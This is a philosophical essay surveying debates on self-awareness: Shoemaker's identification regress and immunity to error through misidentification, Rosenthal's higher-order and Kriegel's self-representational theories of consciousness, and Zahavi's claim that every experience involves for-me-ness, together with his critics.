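Sydney Shoemaker's paper "Self-Reference and Self-Awareness" (1968) is about where a belief like "I am that shopper" comes from. He considers someone who has an object before her, such as a figure in a mirror, and judges that it is herself. His version of the identification regress spells out what such a judgment requires:

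1. To identify an object as herself, a person must either (a) find something true of it that she independently knows to be true of herself and that marks it out as her, or (b) find that it stands to her in a relation in which only she could stand to herself, such as being in the same place.
2. In case (a), she must already know that she has the identifying feature. In case (b), she must know that she stands in that relation to the object.
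3. Either way, she needs some knowledge about herself that cannot rest on the identification it is meant to support.
4. This knowledge may rest on another identification, but then steps 1 to 3 apply to that one as well.
5. The series would never end if all self-knowledge rested on identification, so some of it does not.

Perry's discovery fits case (a). He presumably worked out from the thickening trail that whoever was spilling the sugar had gone round the counter as often as he had. To do so, he had to know that he had been going round it. An example of case (b) is a woman who sees a live picture of her office and recognises herself as the figure in the chair by the window. To recognise herself, she has to know that she is sitting in that chair.

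Step 4 allows for chains of self-identification. A woman at the hairdresser's may recognise herself in the far mirror by the green cape she sees on herself in the near one. She may have recognised herself in the near mirror because the figure there raised a hand when she did. Shoemaker grants that in a world full of mirrors people might often rely on such chains. But the woman knew that she was raising her hand without looking for someone with a raised hand.

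Someone might object that an inner object differs from a figure in a mirror, because if introspection showed each person a self that nobody else could observe, the woman would have no one to confuse with herself. Shoemaker's answer, as Zahavi reports it, is that being the private object of *her* introspection is one more identifying feature. She can use it only if she knows that she is the one introspecting, and if that knowledge also rested on identification, the regress would start again.

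Perhaps she doesn't have to know this, and is simply disposed to think "I am in pain" whenever introspection reveals a pain. That would work, but she would no longer be identifying anything as herself, so anyone who suggests this accepts Shoemaker's conclusion. The suggestion is also a first hint that something quite modest could stop the regress.

### "I feel pain" and "I am bleeding"

The regress argument doesn't show *which* self-knowledge is free of identification. In notes he dictated in the 1930s, Ludwig Wittgenstein had already described a way to tell. *Self-Identification and Self-Reference* quotes his example of a man who feels a pain in his arm after an accident, sees a broken arm at his side and takes it for his own, when it is his neighbour's. The paper calls this a use of "I" "as object", which involves recognising a particular person. "I have toothache" is a use "as subject".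 Wittgenstein thought that a speaker could no more mistake someone else for himself here than moan "with pain by mistake".

Shoemaker turned this into a definition, which *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media* quotes. A statement "*a* is φ" is subject to error through misidentification if the following is possible: the speaker knows that some particular thing is φ, and she goes wrong in saying "*a* is φ" only because she mistakes that thing for *a*. If this cannot happen, the statement is immune to error through misidentification. Shoemaker's own examples make good pairs:

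| Immune | Open to misidentification | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel pain" | "I am bleeding" | The bleeding leg she sees is someone else's |
| "I am waving my arm" | "My arm is moving" | The moving arm in the mirror is her neighbour's |
| "I see a canary" | "I have a beard" | The bearded face in the mirror is another man's |

In every case on the right, the speaker is correct that *someone* is bleeding, or moving an arm, or bearded, and wrong only about who. When a woman feels a pain and says "I feel pain", she cannot have felt someone else's pain and mistaken it for her own.

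A judgment that is immune to error through misidentification can still be false. The woman might mistake a sensation of cold for a pain, which would make "I feel pain" false, but she would be wrong about what she feels, not about who feels it.

Immunity also depends on how the speaker knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the case of a man called Smith who overhears his analyst say that Smith is jealous. He concludes "I am jealous", but the analyst meant a different Smith. He couldn't have made that mistake if he had gone by his own feeling of jealousy. For the same reason, Gareth Evans thought Shoemaker was wrong to limit immunity to psychological statements. A woman who sees crossed legs under a crowded table may be wrong that they are hers. If she feels that her legs are crossed, she doesn't need to identify whose they are, even though her statement is about her body.

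The woman who said that she had had a headache since lunch was relying partly on memory, which is harder to classify. Shoemaker introduced the idea of quasi-memories, which are like a person's memories of her own experiences except that they may derive from someone else's past. If she could have one, she might be right that somebody had a headache at lunchtime but wrong that it was her. She wouldn't have confused herself with any particular person, because she had nobody else in mind. James Pryor therefore distinguishes Shoemaker's kind of error, in which one particular person is confused with another, from a mistake only about *which* person something is true of. Memory may be immune to the first error but not the second. So her present pain and her memory of lunchtime may both give her knowledge without identification, even if the memory is less secure.

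### Is the rule for "I" enough?

Shoemaker has shown that some self-knowledge does not rest on identification, but this leaves open what it does rest on. One possibility is that the experience itself has first-personal content, so that introspection presents a person not just with pain but with *my pain*. She would then not need to identify whose pain it is. Some philosophers conclude that such an experience is already a form of self-consciousness, which is the explanation that a defender of pre-reflective self-awareness needs. It would neatly explain immunity to error through misidentification, but it isn't the only possible explanation.

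David Kaplan's much simpler rule is that "I" refers to whoever produces it. A speaker doesn't have to pick out the right person before she says "I", and if Kaplan is right, she cannot fail to refer to herself.

But the rule concerns only reference, so she can't learn from it that she has a headache. Anscombe's society of people who all call themselves "A" also counts against relying on the rule alone. Each speaker's "A" refers to the speaker, as Kaplan's rule requires, yet these people may regard their own actions as they regard anyone else's. We could amend the rule to say that a person uses "I" to refer to herself *as herself*, but that is what we wanted to explain. Several philosophers, including Lucy O'Brien, answer that the rule was meant to explain only what "I" refers to, not self-consciousness.

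Anscombe's people find out what A is doing by observation, as they find out what B is doing. Suppose they could also report "A is in pain" directly when they were in pain, without checking whose wrist had the letter on it, and could say what A was about to do because they had just decided to do it. They would then be much more like us, and nothing in the example suggests that they would also need to experience each pain as their own.

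### Information that only concerns its owner

The rule becomes more plausible when we combine it with a source of information that only ever concerns the person who has it. Perry's 2022 paper describes such sources. Interoception (sensing conditions inside one's own body) and introspection are normally ways of finding out about oneself. No inner word or idea has to indicate whom the information is about. Even ordinary sight can work like this. When Perry sees a waiter put down a full mug, he learns that *he* has a beer in front of him, and he reaches for it without having to work out whose arm to extend.

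Christopher Peacocke gives a simpler case, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Self and Self-Knowledge*. A sea creature that drifts from place to place and regulates its temperature might remember that it was hotter there than it is here without representing *itself* as having been hotter. It never registers any other creature's temperature, so it doesn't need to record whose temperature it was. The same would be true of a machine with a channel that monitored only its own states.

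Evans illustrates this by comparing "I" with "here." A man who feels the heat and thinks "It's hot here" can't have the wrong place, because his skin responds only to the temperature around him. He hasn't found a hot place and then identified it as the place where he is. Few people would infer that he must already have been aware of the place *as here*. So we shouldn't be too quick to infer from "I have a headache" that the woman was already aware of the headache as hers.

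The difficulty with this explanation is that Peacocke's creature doesn't think "I" at all. He calls its condition self-representation of Degree 0, and reserves Degree 1 for creatures that represent themselves as themselves. A private source of information explains why a person has no one to identify, but not why her thought is about herself as herself.

Evans gives at least part of the answer by connecting "I"-thoughts to ways of gaining information and ways of acting on it. When the woman thinks "I have a headache", she takes an aspirin instead of offering it to her friend. She can also combine what she feels with what a doctor tells her or what she sees in a mirror. Peacocke's creature can't do this. Philosophers disagree about whether such abilities are enough for self-consciousness, but if something is missing, Shoemaker's argument doesn't show that it is an experience.

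A defender of pre-reflective self-awareness could object that information alone isn't enough. If the woman were merely inclined to say "I have a headache", with nothing hurting, it is doubtful that she would know anything. That seems right, but the further thing she needs is a headache that hurts, and nobody denies that she has one. Dretske and the phenomenologists disagree about whether a headache can hurt only if she is also aware of *her experience of it*. That question belongs to the consciousness regress, and the identification regress doesn't help to settle it.

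The explanation from first-personal content also has trouble with Evans's example of the crossed legs. Crossed legs are not an experience, so their position can't include an awareness of itself. The defender would have to say that the *feeling* of crossed legs presents them as the woman's own. This may be true, but it isn't needed to explain why she cannot confuse them with someone else's, because she feels only her own legs in this way.

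The defender may answer that "my pain" describes how the pain is present to the person who has it, and was never meant to work like a label. Experiences may well be like that, but we would need some other reason to think so, because stopping the regress doesn't require it.

### Why Shoemaker added no further awareness

Shoemaker saw his result as an objection to the view that people know about themselves by perceiving something. In 1984 he wrote that self-awareness is "awareness of facts unmediated by awareness of objects". The woman is aware *that* she has a headache without being presented to herself as an object. He added that being presented with such an object wouldn't help, since she would still have to identify it as herself.

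He thus sided with David Hume, who looked into himself and reported finding only perceptions such as heat or cold, never a self that had them. The opposing argument is that in introspection a person perceives her own mental properties, and anyone who perceives a property perceives the thing that has it, so she must perceive herself. Shoemaker agreed that if people were introspectively aware of themselves as objects, this would have to be a kind of perception, but he denied that introspection is perception.

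He returned to the question in three lectures called "Self-knowledge and inner sense". *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* explains that the view he opposed is attractive because being aware that one is seeing a red after-image seems rather like perceiving something. Shoemaker argued that if introspection were an inner sense, a person could lack it as others lack sight. She might be intelligent and rational, understand what pain is, and be in pain, yet have to learn of her pain by watching her own behaviour. He called such a person self-blind and argued that no such person could exist. On his view, when a rational person who has the concept of pain is in pain, she is already in a position to know it without any inner perception.

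Phenomenologists can correctly point out that pre-reflective self-awareness isn't supposed to be perception, or awareness of an object, so Shoemaker's arguments don't rule it out. Zahavi, who accepts much of what Shoemaker says against the perceptual model, goes on to conclude that such awareness must exist. But Shoemaker's premises require only some *knowledge* that doesn't rest on identification. The woman's judgment "I have a headache", made because her head hurts, meets that requirement by itself.

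## Higher-order and self-representational answers, 1986 to 2009

Shoemaker's argument does not affect the consciousness regress. David Rosenthal argued in "Two Concepts of Consciousness" (1986) that this regress stops at a thought the person doesn't know she is having. Uriah Kriegel, who set out his alternative most fully in a 2009 book, thinks the regress never starts, because a conscious state represents itself.

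### A thought nobody notices

Both philosophers accept premise 2 of the consciousness regress, which Rosenthal calls the transitivity principle. It says that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, regards the principle as a piece of common sense that any theory has to explain rather than as part of a theory, though Dretske would disagree.

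Giustina and Kriegel, in *Two Kinds of Introspection*, reconstruct how Rosenthal gets from this principle to his higher-order theory. Suppose a woman has a conscious desire for pistachio gelato. Her awareness of the desire can't be another desire, because she may be on a diet and wish she didn't want gelato. Rosenthal thinks it isn't a perception either, since it has no sense organ and no qualities of its own like the colours in sight, so it must be a thought. The thought must be a separate state from the desire, because wanting to eat gelato and thinking that one wants to are different attitudes with different contents. She also can't have reached the thought by conscious inference, because someone whose therapist convinces her that she is angry with her mother may know about the anger while it remains unconscious.

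If this thought had to be conscious too, she would need a thought about it, and the regress would begin. Rosenthal's answer is that the thought is normally unconscious. It becomes conscious only if she has a further thought about it, and he thinks that this is what happens in introspection:

| State | Rough content | Before she introspects | While she introspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | "I eat gelato" | Conscious | Conscious |
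| Second-order thought | "I desire that I eat gelato" | Unconscious | Conscious |
| Third-order thought | "I think that I desire that I eat gelato" | Absent | Unconscious |

The series is finite because the highest-order thought is always unconscious. Psychologists would have to determine whether people can also have a conscious third-order thought, with an unconscious fourth-order thought above it.

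Rosenthal's view is close to what defenders of pre-reflective self-awareness believe. On both views, the woman with the headache is already aware of it while she reads her novel, and she becomes conscious of that awareness when her friend asks how she is. But Rosenthal takes the earlier awareness to be a separate, unconscious thought.

But his theory doesn't support the dependence claim. If her headache had been unconscious all afternoon, her friend's question might have prompted the second- and third-order thoughts together. The headache would then have become conscious at the same moment she began reflecting on it, so she could have reflected on it without having been aware of it before.

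Peter Carruthers proposed a variant on which a state is conscious if the person is *disposed* to have a thought about it, even if no such thought occurs. This is the "mere capacity" way out of the regress. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, object that being disposed to see something isn't seeing it, so being disposed to become aware of a headache isn't being aware of it. They also point out that people are disposed to notice the feeling in their left foot when someone mentions it, even if they weren't conscious of it before. These objections seem right if the transitivity principle is true. Someone who doubts the principle could still accept that people have this capacity and drop the claim that it amounts to awareness.

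### Why should a thought make anything hurt?

Zahavi asks why a mental state should become conscious just because an unconscious state has it as an object. If neither a headache nor the thought about it is conscious by itself, it is hard to see how the two together could feel like anything.

Part of the answer is that the thought isn't supposed to change the headache. Rosenthal holds that being conscious consists in being the object of a suitable thought. Giustina and Kriegel compare becoming conscious to becoming an uncle. Nothing changes in a man when his sister has a child, because being an uncle consists in being related to the child in a certain way. If the thought had to change the headache to make it conscious, we would still need to explain that change.

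On Rosenthal's view, the higher-order thought can make a person aware of something without itself being conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal cite subliminal priming, in which people respond to things they haven't consciously seen. Scholarpedia's *Higher-order theories of consciousness* adds that thinking of a thing as present is enough to be conscious of it. If being conscious of something is understood this way, premise 4 of the regress is false, because it requires the further state to be conscious.

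Alvin Goldman raised the problem of the rock. Thinking about a rock doesn't make it conscious, so why should thinking about a headache make the headache conscious? Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that a person can think of herself as being in pain but not as being in a rock state. She can also think of herself as having a liver that is breaking down bilirubin, but such thoughts don't arise spontaneously the way thoughts about her pains do.

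Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, argues that this kind of reply is tempting only if we forget that the thought does not change the state it is about. If the thought changed the headache, it might well matter what kind of thing a headache is. But if being conscious *is* being the object of a certain kind of thought, limiting this to mental states looks arbitrary.

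The comparison with uncles helps Rosenthal here because it shows that a relational property can belong only to certain kinds of thing without this being arbitrary. A rock can't become an uncle, even though becoming one involves no inner change. But the comparison also exposes a gap in his account, since we know everything about what it is to be an uncle once we know the family tree, whereas someone could know that a woman has a headache and an unconscious thought about it and still wonder why it hurts.

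The problem gets worse when the thought is mistaken. Suppose a woman has the unconscious thought that she is seeing red. She may be seeing red, seeing green, or in no visual state at all. Weisberg and Rosenthal think that for her, it would be like seeing red in all three cases. They compare the third case to Macbeth, who is aware, in a sense, of a dagger that isn't there, and they conclude that a person can be in a conscious state that doesn't exist.

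If so, the experience never depended on a relation between two states, because the thought alone was enough. Rosenthal notes that a higher-order theorist could stipulate that such mistakes never happen. But he and Weisberg recognise that this would leave open which state explains the experience in the ordinary case, and on their view it is the thought.

This is hard to believe about pain. If a doctor persuades a woman that she must have a headache that she doesn't feel, her thought "I have a headache" won't hurt, however firmly she believes it. On this theory, a thought with the same content could hurt, even when there was no headache, if she hadn't consciously inferred it. It is unclear why the way she came to have the thought should make so much difference.

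Weisberg and Rosenthal appeal to evidence that people are sometimes wrong about their own perceptions. In change blindness, someone looking at a scene fails to notice that an object has changed. It seems to her that she still sees the object as it was, although experiments show that her visual system has registered the new feature. This would be a mismatch between her visual state and her awareness of it. But her visual system might also have kept a representation of the old feature, and that representation might be the conscious one. In that case she isn't wrong about what she consciously sees, and the evidence doesn't favour the higher-order theory.

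So Zahavi's question remains unanswered, although it isn't a refutation. Husserl and Henrich didn't explain why any state is conscious either, but they treated self-awareness as basic, whereas Rosenthal set out to explain consciousness in terms of things that aren't conscious.

### How the thought can be about *her* headache

The other reply is the Heidelberg School's circularity objection, which Zahavi restates in terms of mental states. An unconscious thought isn't acquainted with itself, so it seems unable to recognise that the headache belongs to the same mind.

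Weisberg and Rosenthal have a good answer, which is that the higher-order thought already has the form "I, myself, am in such-and-such a state". The person doesn't first notice a headache and then work out whose it is. Their theory needs this form anyway, because if one person became directly aware of another's headache, that would not make the headache conscious. Zahavi's demand for recognition also seems misplaced, because people recognise things and mental states don't, and Shoemaker had shown that a person can know about her own pain without recognising anyone.

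A defender of the objection can ask where the thought gets its "I". The rule that "I" refers to whoever has the thought isn't enough, since Ernst understood that rule and still didn't realise that the voice on the answering machine was his own. But Evans's account of "I", in terms of how a person gains information and acts on it, could also apply to unconscious thoughts. A woman absorbed in a novel may take an aspirin for her headache without noticing. If abilities like this are enough for an "I"-thought, she needs no earlier acquaintance with herself. The Heidelberg philosophers would deny that they are enough, but the charge of circularity doesn't show this.

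The answer isn't open to every higher-order theorist. Sam Coleman, for instance, denies that the thoughts that make states conscious refer to a self.

Another objection to the theory is that it requires every creature with conscious experiences to have "I"-thoughts about its own mental states. *Representationalisms* contrasts this with the first-order view, on which such thoughts are a more advanced product of cognition or social life. Carruthers accepted the requirement. He held that a creature that can't think about mental states *as* mental states has no conscious experiences, and concluded that there is nothing it is like for most animals or young infants to feel pain. Zahavi reports that Carruthers considered it something of a scandal that philosophers gave any weight to intuitions to the contrary. Rosenthal's requirement is less demanding, since the self in these thoughts need only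 be a bare bearer of states. Even so, it seems more reasonable to doubt the theory than to doubt that a newborn baby feels pain.

Giustina and Kriegel raise a related problem about concepts. They imagine Sacha, who has never been able to taste anything until he is cured and tries pistachio gelato. He can attend to the experience, but he has no concept for it, so they argue that his introspection can't be a thought. Weisberg and Rosenthal point out in a similar context that people can conceive of far more shades than they have names for, by comparative concepts such as "lighter than". That helps less with Sacha, who has no other tastes to compare this one with. He could perhaps think "I'm having *this* experience", but he would have to pick the experience out before he could think of it as "this".

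### Kriegel's argument by elimination

Kriegel argues for self-representation by ruling out the alternatives. Either nothing represents a conscious state, or an unconscious state does, or another conscious state does, or it represents itself. The steps, which he sets out in different papers, come to this:

1. If a state is conscious, the person is aware of it.
2. Being aware of something involves representing it.
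3. So some state represents each conscious state.
4. If this is always another conscious state, the series never ends.
5. If it is an unconscious state, we can't explain why premise 1 seems so obvious.
6. Therefore every conscious state represents itself.

According to Premise 1, something represents the state. Those who side with Dretske reject this premise. Gertler (2012), in *Conscious states as objects of awareness*, argues that Kriegel's case for it leaves room for a less radical view of how consciousness and awareness are related, and thinks this view would keep the main benefits of Kriegel's theory.

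Premise 4 has the same gap as Aristotle's argument, since the series would also end if only the second state represented itself. Higher-order theorists can't dismiss this possibility as mysterious, because Rosenthal himself accepts that some states represent themselves, as Kriegel (2003) points out in *Consciousness as Intransitive Self-Consciousness*. Kriegel can reply that conscious states probably form a natural kind, so they should all be conscious for the same underlying reason. This is a reasonable hope for a theory, but it isn't part of the regress argument.

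Most of the argument therefore depends on premise 5. Kriegel (2016), in *Brentano's Dual-Framing Theory of Consciousness*, explains that if people were aware of their conscious states only through something unconscious, it would be puzzling that those states immediately strike them as ones they are aware of.

Rosenthal's theory could explain why premise 1 seems obvious even if the awareness is normally unconscious. When a woman asks herself whether she is aware of her headache, she introspects, and on his theory her awareness then becomes conscious. She will always find it when she looks, much as someone who opens a refrigerator always finds the light on. But premise 1 would also seem obvious if it were false and people weren't aware of their experiences until they checked. The best defence of unconscious awareness thus weakens the case that people have any awareness of their experiences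 before reflection.

In 2007 Kriegel also argued that Rosenthal can't explain why people's awareness of their conscious states is immediate. For Rosenthal, it is immediate because they didn't reach it by conscious inference. Kriegel replies that conscious inferences have to start from conscious states, and that on Rosenthal's theory a headache is unconscious until the person has a thought about it. So no one could consciously infer the thought from the headache, and Rosenthal's restriction to awareness reached without conscious inference excludes nothing. This objection seems to fail, because the restriction still excludes conscious inferences from other things, such as what a therapist says, and those were the cases it was meant to exclude.

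Kriegel mentions a better objection from Bernard Kobes. Suppose that training or surgery made someone with a headache conscious of the process of inference that produces her higher-order thoughts. By Rosenthal's rule, her headache would then stop being conscious, yet learning more about her own mind could not plausibly have this effect. Rosenthal could answer that her awareness of the headache might still *seem* direct to her, as seeing still seems direct to people who know how the eye works. But in Kobes's case she is conscious of the inference itself, which is more than knowing that it takes place.

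### One state or two parts?

Rosenthal argued that a desire and a thought about it are two states because they differ in attitude. Kriegel answers that one state can combine two attitudes. For example, a man who is glad that the weather is nice both believes that it is nice and wants it to be, and his belief is part of his gladness.

That leaves the question of how a state can represent itself. Kriegel observes that naturalistic theories of representation usually require the thing represented to cause the representation, as a tree causes someone to see it, and nothing can cause itself. In 2007 he proposed dividing the conscious state into two parts, one of which represents the other. By representing the other part, it can represent the whole state, as a painting of a cabinet's front door can represent the cabinet.

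Kriegel distinguishes this from Rosenthal's theory by adding that a real psychological process must bind the two parts together. He thinks that an experience and the awareness of it make up a conscious state only if the brain integrates them, just as atoms make up a molecule only if they are bonded.

Weisberg and Rosenthal ask what the binding contributes. If the part that represents the headache occurred without the headache, the woman would still be aware of herself as having one. By the transitivity principle, which Kriegel accepts, that should be enough for her to feel pain. Kriegel needs to explain why awareness makes a difference only when it is bound to its object. He says that binding should affect what the whole state can cause, so experiments could in principle distinguish the theories. But different effects wouldn't show that only the bound state was conscious.

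The division also raises a problem for the elimination argument. If the representing part directly represents only the rest of the state, it resembles Rosenthal's unconscious thought, except that it is inside the state. If it must also represent itself directly, the problem about causation returns.

Kriegel later identified a second regress, similar to the internal regress in Brentano's theory. Some properties of a conscious state, such as occurring on a Wednesday, don't show up in experience. A self-representational theorist will presumably say that the properties that do show up are the ones the state represents itself as having. If representing things is not one of these properties, it is unclear why an experience of a tree strikes us as directed at a tree. If it is, the state must represent its representing of itself, then its representing of *that*, and so on.

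### Does inner awareness show up in experience?

In his 2009 book, Kriegel claims that people are *conscious* of their inner awareness even when they aren't introspecting, which would support premise 5 more directly. He thinks that someone looking at a rainbow has, at the edge of her consciousness, an awareness of her own experience, and that this awareness is in the background almost all the time. Joseph Levine similarly finds it bizarre to suppose that a person who sees a ripe tomato is conscious of the tomato but not of her consciousness of it.

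Other philosophers report no such thing. Coleman says that when he tries to attend to his awareness of red, he finds only red. Michael Lockwood compares awareness to a searchlight that shows us things but is never one of the things we see. Mihálik (2022) points out in *Inner Awareness as a Mark of the Mental* that these conflicting reports cancel each other out, so he examines two arguments that might settle the dispute.

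David Chalmers argues from blurred vision. When a man squints at a computer screen, he notices a change but doesn't think the screen has changed, so he must be aware of his seeing as well as of the screen. Mihálik adds that the man can notice the blur while his attention stays on the screen, so he needn't be introspecting.

Mihálik replies by distinguishing outer from inner awareness. The man's outer awareness is his seeing of the screen, and his inner awareness is his awareness of that seeing. The blur belongs to the seeing, so a higher-order theorist can agree that the man is aware of his blurred vision and add that an unconscious thought makes him aware of it. The example does not show that he is also conscious of that thought.

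Michelle Montague starts from P. F. Strawson's observation that people naturally distinguish the things they see from their seeing of them. She thinks the best explanation is that conscious experience reveals itself to us as what it is. Mihálik suggests instead that young children learn the distinction by finding that their view of a thing changes when they blink or move their heads, though the thing stays the same. This explanation seems at least as plausible, and it doesn't require children to be conscious of their inner awareness.

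Mihálik concludes only that unconscious inner awareness is possible, and he is right about that. Premise 5 then lacks support from experience, and the elimination argument still leaves two options. But his reply to Chalmers does not help someone who doubts that there is any inner awareness. If the man really is aware of his seeing while he attends to the screen, then at least in this case he has the awareness that Dretske thought unnecessary. Dretske's defenders would have to say that the man is aware only of seeing the screen less clearly, or of the screen's *looking* blurred, and that neither is awareness of an experience.

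### Is a self-representing state its own object?

Zahavi agrees with Kriegel that awareness of an experience belongs to the experience itself, but disagrees that this awareness is a representation. According to Antonelli, Zahavi and the Heidelberg philosophers criticize Brentano for modelling a state's being conscious on a person's being conscious *of* something, which makes the state its own object. The same criticism applies to Kriegel. Zahavi holds that whatever appears to a person as an object appears as something other than her experience of it. If so, replacing an external object with an internal one would only give her another object, not an awareness of her own experience.

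Kriegel could answer that "object" has a weaker meaning, in which the object of a representation is whatever it represents. An experience can be its own object in this sense without attracting the person's attention or seeming to her like a thing she is facing. Zahavi's argument doesn't exclude this, because it is about how objects appear in experience, and a theory of representation needn't take a position on that.

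But Kriegel's own description of inner awareness makes his position harder to defend. He lists it among the things at the edge of consciousness, such as street noise that a reader is barely aware of. Husserl had warned against this comparison, because an unnoticed noise is still an object. If inner awareness is like background noise, Zahavi's objection succeeds. Kriegel would do better to say that an experience represents itself quite differently from how it represents a noise, but then he would have to explain the difference.

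Kriegel argues against a non-representational awareness on the grounds that nobody has explained what it would be. In *Subjective Consciousness* (2009), he defends the hypothesis that awareness is representation, partly because representation is our only clear and familiar model of awareness, and partly because the hypothesis would make consciousness easier to explain in physical terms. By that standard, an awareness without an object is mysterious, especially since philosophers describe it mainly by denying that it is like anything else.

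This is a reasonable complaint against Zahavi, who says much more about what pre-reflective self-awareness isn't than about what it is. But it has less force coming from Kriegel. In familiar cases of representation, a thing causes a separate state that represents it, and Kriegel admits that a state can't stand in that relation to itself. So the model is clear in the undisputed cases but obscure in the one where he needs it. His two-part version restores the clarity by making one part represent another, but this brings it much closer to Rosenthal's view.

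### Representing itself as itself

A state might also represent itself without representing itself *as* itself. A notice in an office drawer that reads "Every paper in this drawer is confidential" applies to itself, since it is one of the papers, but nothing in it identifies it as the notice someone is reading. A mental state could be about itself in the same way, for instance by representing whatever is going on in a certain part of the brain and being located there itself. This would no more be self-awareness than Mach's seeing himself in the mirror without recognizing himself.

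Kriegel notes in his 2003 paper that a state can't be wrong about its own occurrence, because it has to occur to represent anything. A sign reading "There is a sign here" is guaranteed to be right in the same way. This guarantee doesn't ensure that the state represents itself as itself, and the state could still misrepresent everything else about itself, such as whether it is an experience of red or of green.

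The obvious remedy is to give the state a content like "*this very state* is occurring". This rules out cases like the notice in the drawer, but it doesn't specify whose state it is, just as Frank's anonymous "It hurts" doesn't specify who is in pain. Kriegel wants the person included. In a passage that Antonelli quotes, he says that someone listening to a bagpipe is implicitly aware that the experience is *hers*.

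To include the listener, the content would have to be something like "*I* am having this experience". Weisberg and Rosenthal give the higher-order thought nearly the same content, so it raises the same question about what makes it a thought about oneself as oneself. Making the state represent itself doesn't answer this question, because the listener is not identical with her experience of the bagpipe. So even if Kriegel is right that a conscious state represents itself, he needs the same account of "I" as Rosenthal does to explain how the listener is aware of the experience as her own.

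## Zahavi's claim about all experience and its critics, 1999 to 2025

Kriegel and Zahavi disagree about whether a conscious experience represents itself, but both hold that every conscious experience involves pre-reflective self-awareness. Zahavi argued for this universality claim in *Self-Awareness and Alterity* (1999), and his critics mostly discuss the version in *Subjectivity and Selfhood* (2005). As Schear puts it, the claim is that anyone in a conscious state is pre-reflectively conscious of herself as being in it.

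Zahavi calls what all experiences share "for-me-ness" or "mineness". Zahavi and Kriegel, in *For-Me-Ness*, compare seeing an apple with remembering a banana. The experiences differ in type and object, but each is like something *for the person who has it*. They think this for-me-ness contributes to what an experience is like, which is a stronger claim than that every experience occurs in somebody, just as horse-riding requires a horse. Nobody could pick out for-me-ness by itself, the way one can pick out the taste of lemon. It belongs to how a person experiences things, and it stays the same whatever she experiences. Hume's failure to find a self among his perceptions therefore doesn't count against it.

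### Three supports

In the 2005 book, Zahavi supports the universality claim partly by describing someone who sees an orange, then sees an apple, and then remembers the apple. Both the object and the type of experience change. He thinks that all three experiences are nevertheless present to her in the same first-personal way, and that experiences belonging to different people do not have this in common.

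Howell and Thompson (2016), in *Phenomenally Mine*, object that this confuses how people know about their experiences with what the experiences are like. The woman has access to her experiences that nobody else has, but this access needn't be part of what they are like. Zahavi (2018), in *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, answers that feeling joy is surely a different experience from seeing joy in someone else's face. The two do differ, but perhaps only because she feels joy in one case and sees a smile in the other. The comparison doesn't require her to be aware of her joy as well as feel it.

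Zahavi and Kriegel offer a better comparison, between conscious sight and blindsight, in which a person's visual system registers things she doesn't consciously see. Suppose one person has blindsight for a lemon and another sees it consciously. Both represent its colour and shape, but only the conscious experience presents the lemon *to someone*. Dretske could accept this and still deny that the person who consciously sees the lemon must also be aware of her experience, because what the experience presents to her is the lemon.

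Zahavi also gives what he calls a transcendental argument, meaning one about what makes reflection possible. He combines the regress and circularity arguments of Fichte, the Heidelberg School and Shoemaker to conclude that reflection needs a prior self-awareness that isn't awareness of an object. To extend this to all experience, he adds that people can reflect on any of their mental states, and that they couldn't acquire the necessary self-awareness afterwards.

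The remaining support resembles Sartre's cigarette example. If someone interrupts a man who is reading a story and asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is reading and has been for some time. The argument is that he can answer so quickly because he was aware of reading all along.

Zahavi objects that critics have wrongly attributed two of these arguments to him. In the passage about the reader, he was explaining Sartre. When he called a correct description of conscious life "the best argument to be found", he was reporting what other phenomenologists think. He sympathises with the appeal to description but considers the transcendental argument central. The other two still deserve an answer, because his example of joy is a description, and Schear found that many people are drawn to the argument from ready answers.

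Critics have also proposed counterexamples from drug states, meditation and thought insertion in schizophrenia. In *Experiences without for-me-ness?*, Henriksen and Parnas (2019) reconsider the counterexamples from psychopathology and psychedelics.

### The regress and the picture of reflection

Shoemaker and Zahavi draw different conclusions from the identification regress. Shoemaker concludes that a person can think "I see a canary" without first identifying someone as herself. That thought is already reflective, so his conclusion is about reflection. Schear objects that Zahavi instead keeps the faulty picture of reflection, which puts a gap between a person and her experiences, and adds a second kind of self-awareness to close it.

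Suppose someone argued that a woman would never reach her kitchen if she needed a map to find it, another map to find the first, and so on. It would be simpler to conclude that she can find her kitchen without a map than that she has an inner map she never has to look for.

Schear thinks that a capacity for first-person thought may be all there is to mineness. Someone with this capacity is nearly always in a position to know about her experiences as her own. Her headache isn't an impersonal pain, because she can think of it as hers whenever the occasion arises. A person who can speak French isn't always speaking it, but Schear suspects Zahavi of treating the capacity for first-person thought as if people were constantly exercising it.

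Zahavi's supporters can reply that the woman is able to think of the headache as hers only because she was already aware of it as hers. Schear answers that this explains very little as long as Zahavi simply describes mineness as intrinsic to experience, since we could just as well call it intrinsic to the capacity for first-person thought. He has a point, but his own account is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain how the woman gets from a headache to a thought about herself.

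Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, reviews his earlier proposal for filling this gap. A person who is introspectively aware of thinking grasps *a priori* that she must be the one who is thinking, so she can judge "I am thinking" without ever experiencing an "I". He had treated judgments about one's own body similarly, but he now agrees with Carlota Serrahima that this account is incomplete because it leaves out how the body feels from within. The proposal also starts with someone who is already introspecting, so although it may explain why she says "I", it doesn't establish whether she was aware of her thinking beforehand.

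### "Is the world more than five minutes old?"

Schear responds to the argument from ready answers with a different question. Suppose someone asks the reader whether the world is more than five minutes old, and he immediately says, "Of course it is." Nobody would conclude that he had a subtle background experience of this fact while he was reading. He simply knew it. An immediate answer therefore doesn't show that the person was already experiencing what the answer is about.

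Schear admits that he sometimes feels drawn to the argument. He explains its appeal by saying that the reader already knew he was reading, but that knowing this is different from experiencing himself reading.

The two questions aren't quite alike, because the reader has believed for years that the world is old but only recently started reading. So he must have kept track of what he was doing. But people keep track of many things without experiencing them in the background. For example, he could say just as quickly that it is Tuesday, which became true only today, though he hasn't spent the day experiencing that it is Tuesday.

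The headache is a harder case for Schear. The woman knows about it because it hurts, which isn't how she knows what day it is. But the speed of her answer doesn't settle the old dispute with Dretske over whether a headache can hurt without her being aware of the experience.

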